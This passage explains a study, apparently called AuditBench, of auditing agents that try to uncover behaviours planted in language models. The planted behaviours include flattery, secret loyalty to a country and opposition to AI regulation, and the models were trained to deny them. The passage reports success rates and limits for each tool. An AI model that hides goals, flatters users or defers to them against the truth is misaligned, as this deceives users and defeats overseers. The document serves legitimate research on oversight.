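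Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

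The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, not a person. It could chat with the model and use one additional tool, and it finished by making ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that at least one guess was right. Each tool had 896 runs, 16 on each model.

| Additional tool | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | the agent can only chat with the model | 35.5% |
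| Text completion with a helper | a second model writes many openings, which the tested model continues as plain text | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | the tested model writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | the tested model continues replies that the helper has begun | 51.6% |
| Automated test conversations | the agent reads summaries and transcripts of earlier tests | 30.9% |
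| Honesty steering | the tool changes the tested model's activations to encourage honest answers | 22.3% |

Without the helper, the agent had to write its own openings, and the first three techniques succeeded about 35% of the time, no more often than chatting alone.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Text completion with a helper succeeded in about 85% of runs on models trained on documents, which implies a rate of about 31% on models trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple tools recovered the training material from some document-trained models. A tool may therefore score highly partly because the training method left unusually clear traces, and a flaw that arose by accident might not leave such traces.

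Tools that read or changed activations were less useful than the best prompting tools. On the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. Two of these tools hardly helped on any type of model: sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can try to name, and the logit lens, a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens.

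Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce accurate evidence without improving the audit. The agent sometimes used the tool too little, failed to separate useful output from noise, or failed to guess correctly from the evidence. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger model or a person might use the same tools better.

None of the tools was the kind of state abstraction that produces a policy graph. Sparse autoencoders came closest, because they describe each moment by a short list of active features. But the agent received these lists only for separate points in 50 general prompts. It did not receive groups of similar states, a summary of what the model does in each group, or arrows between the groups.

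A graph might help most with behaviour that develops over a conversation. The agent identified one such hidden behaviour, deferring to users, in 41 of 64 runs when it could read the automated test conversations, compared with 17 when it could only chat. A graph of many conversations could show how often the model abandons a correct answer after a user objects. Chatting was enough to identify flattery, which appears in ordinary replies.

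Every AuditBench model has a planted flaw, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that has none. Because the agent gets ten guesses per run, it could guess wrong nine times and still succeed.
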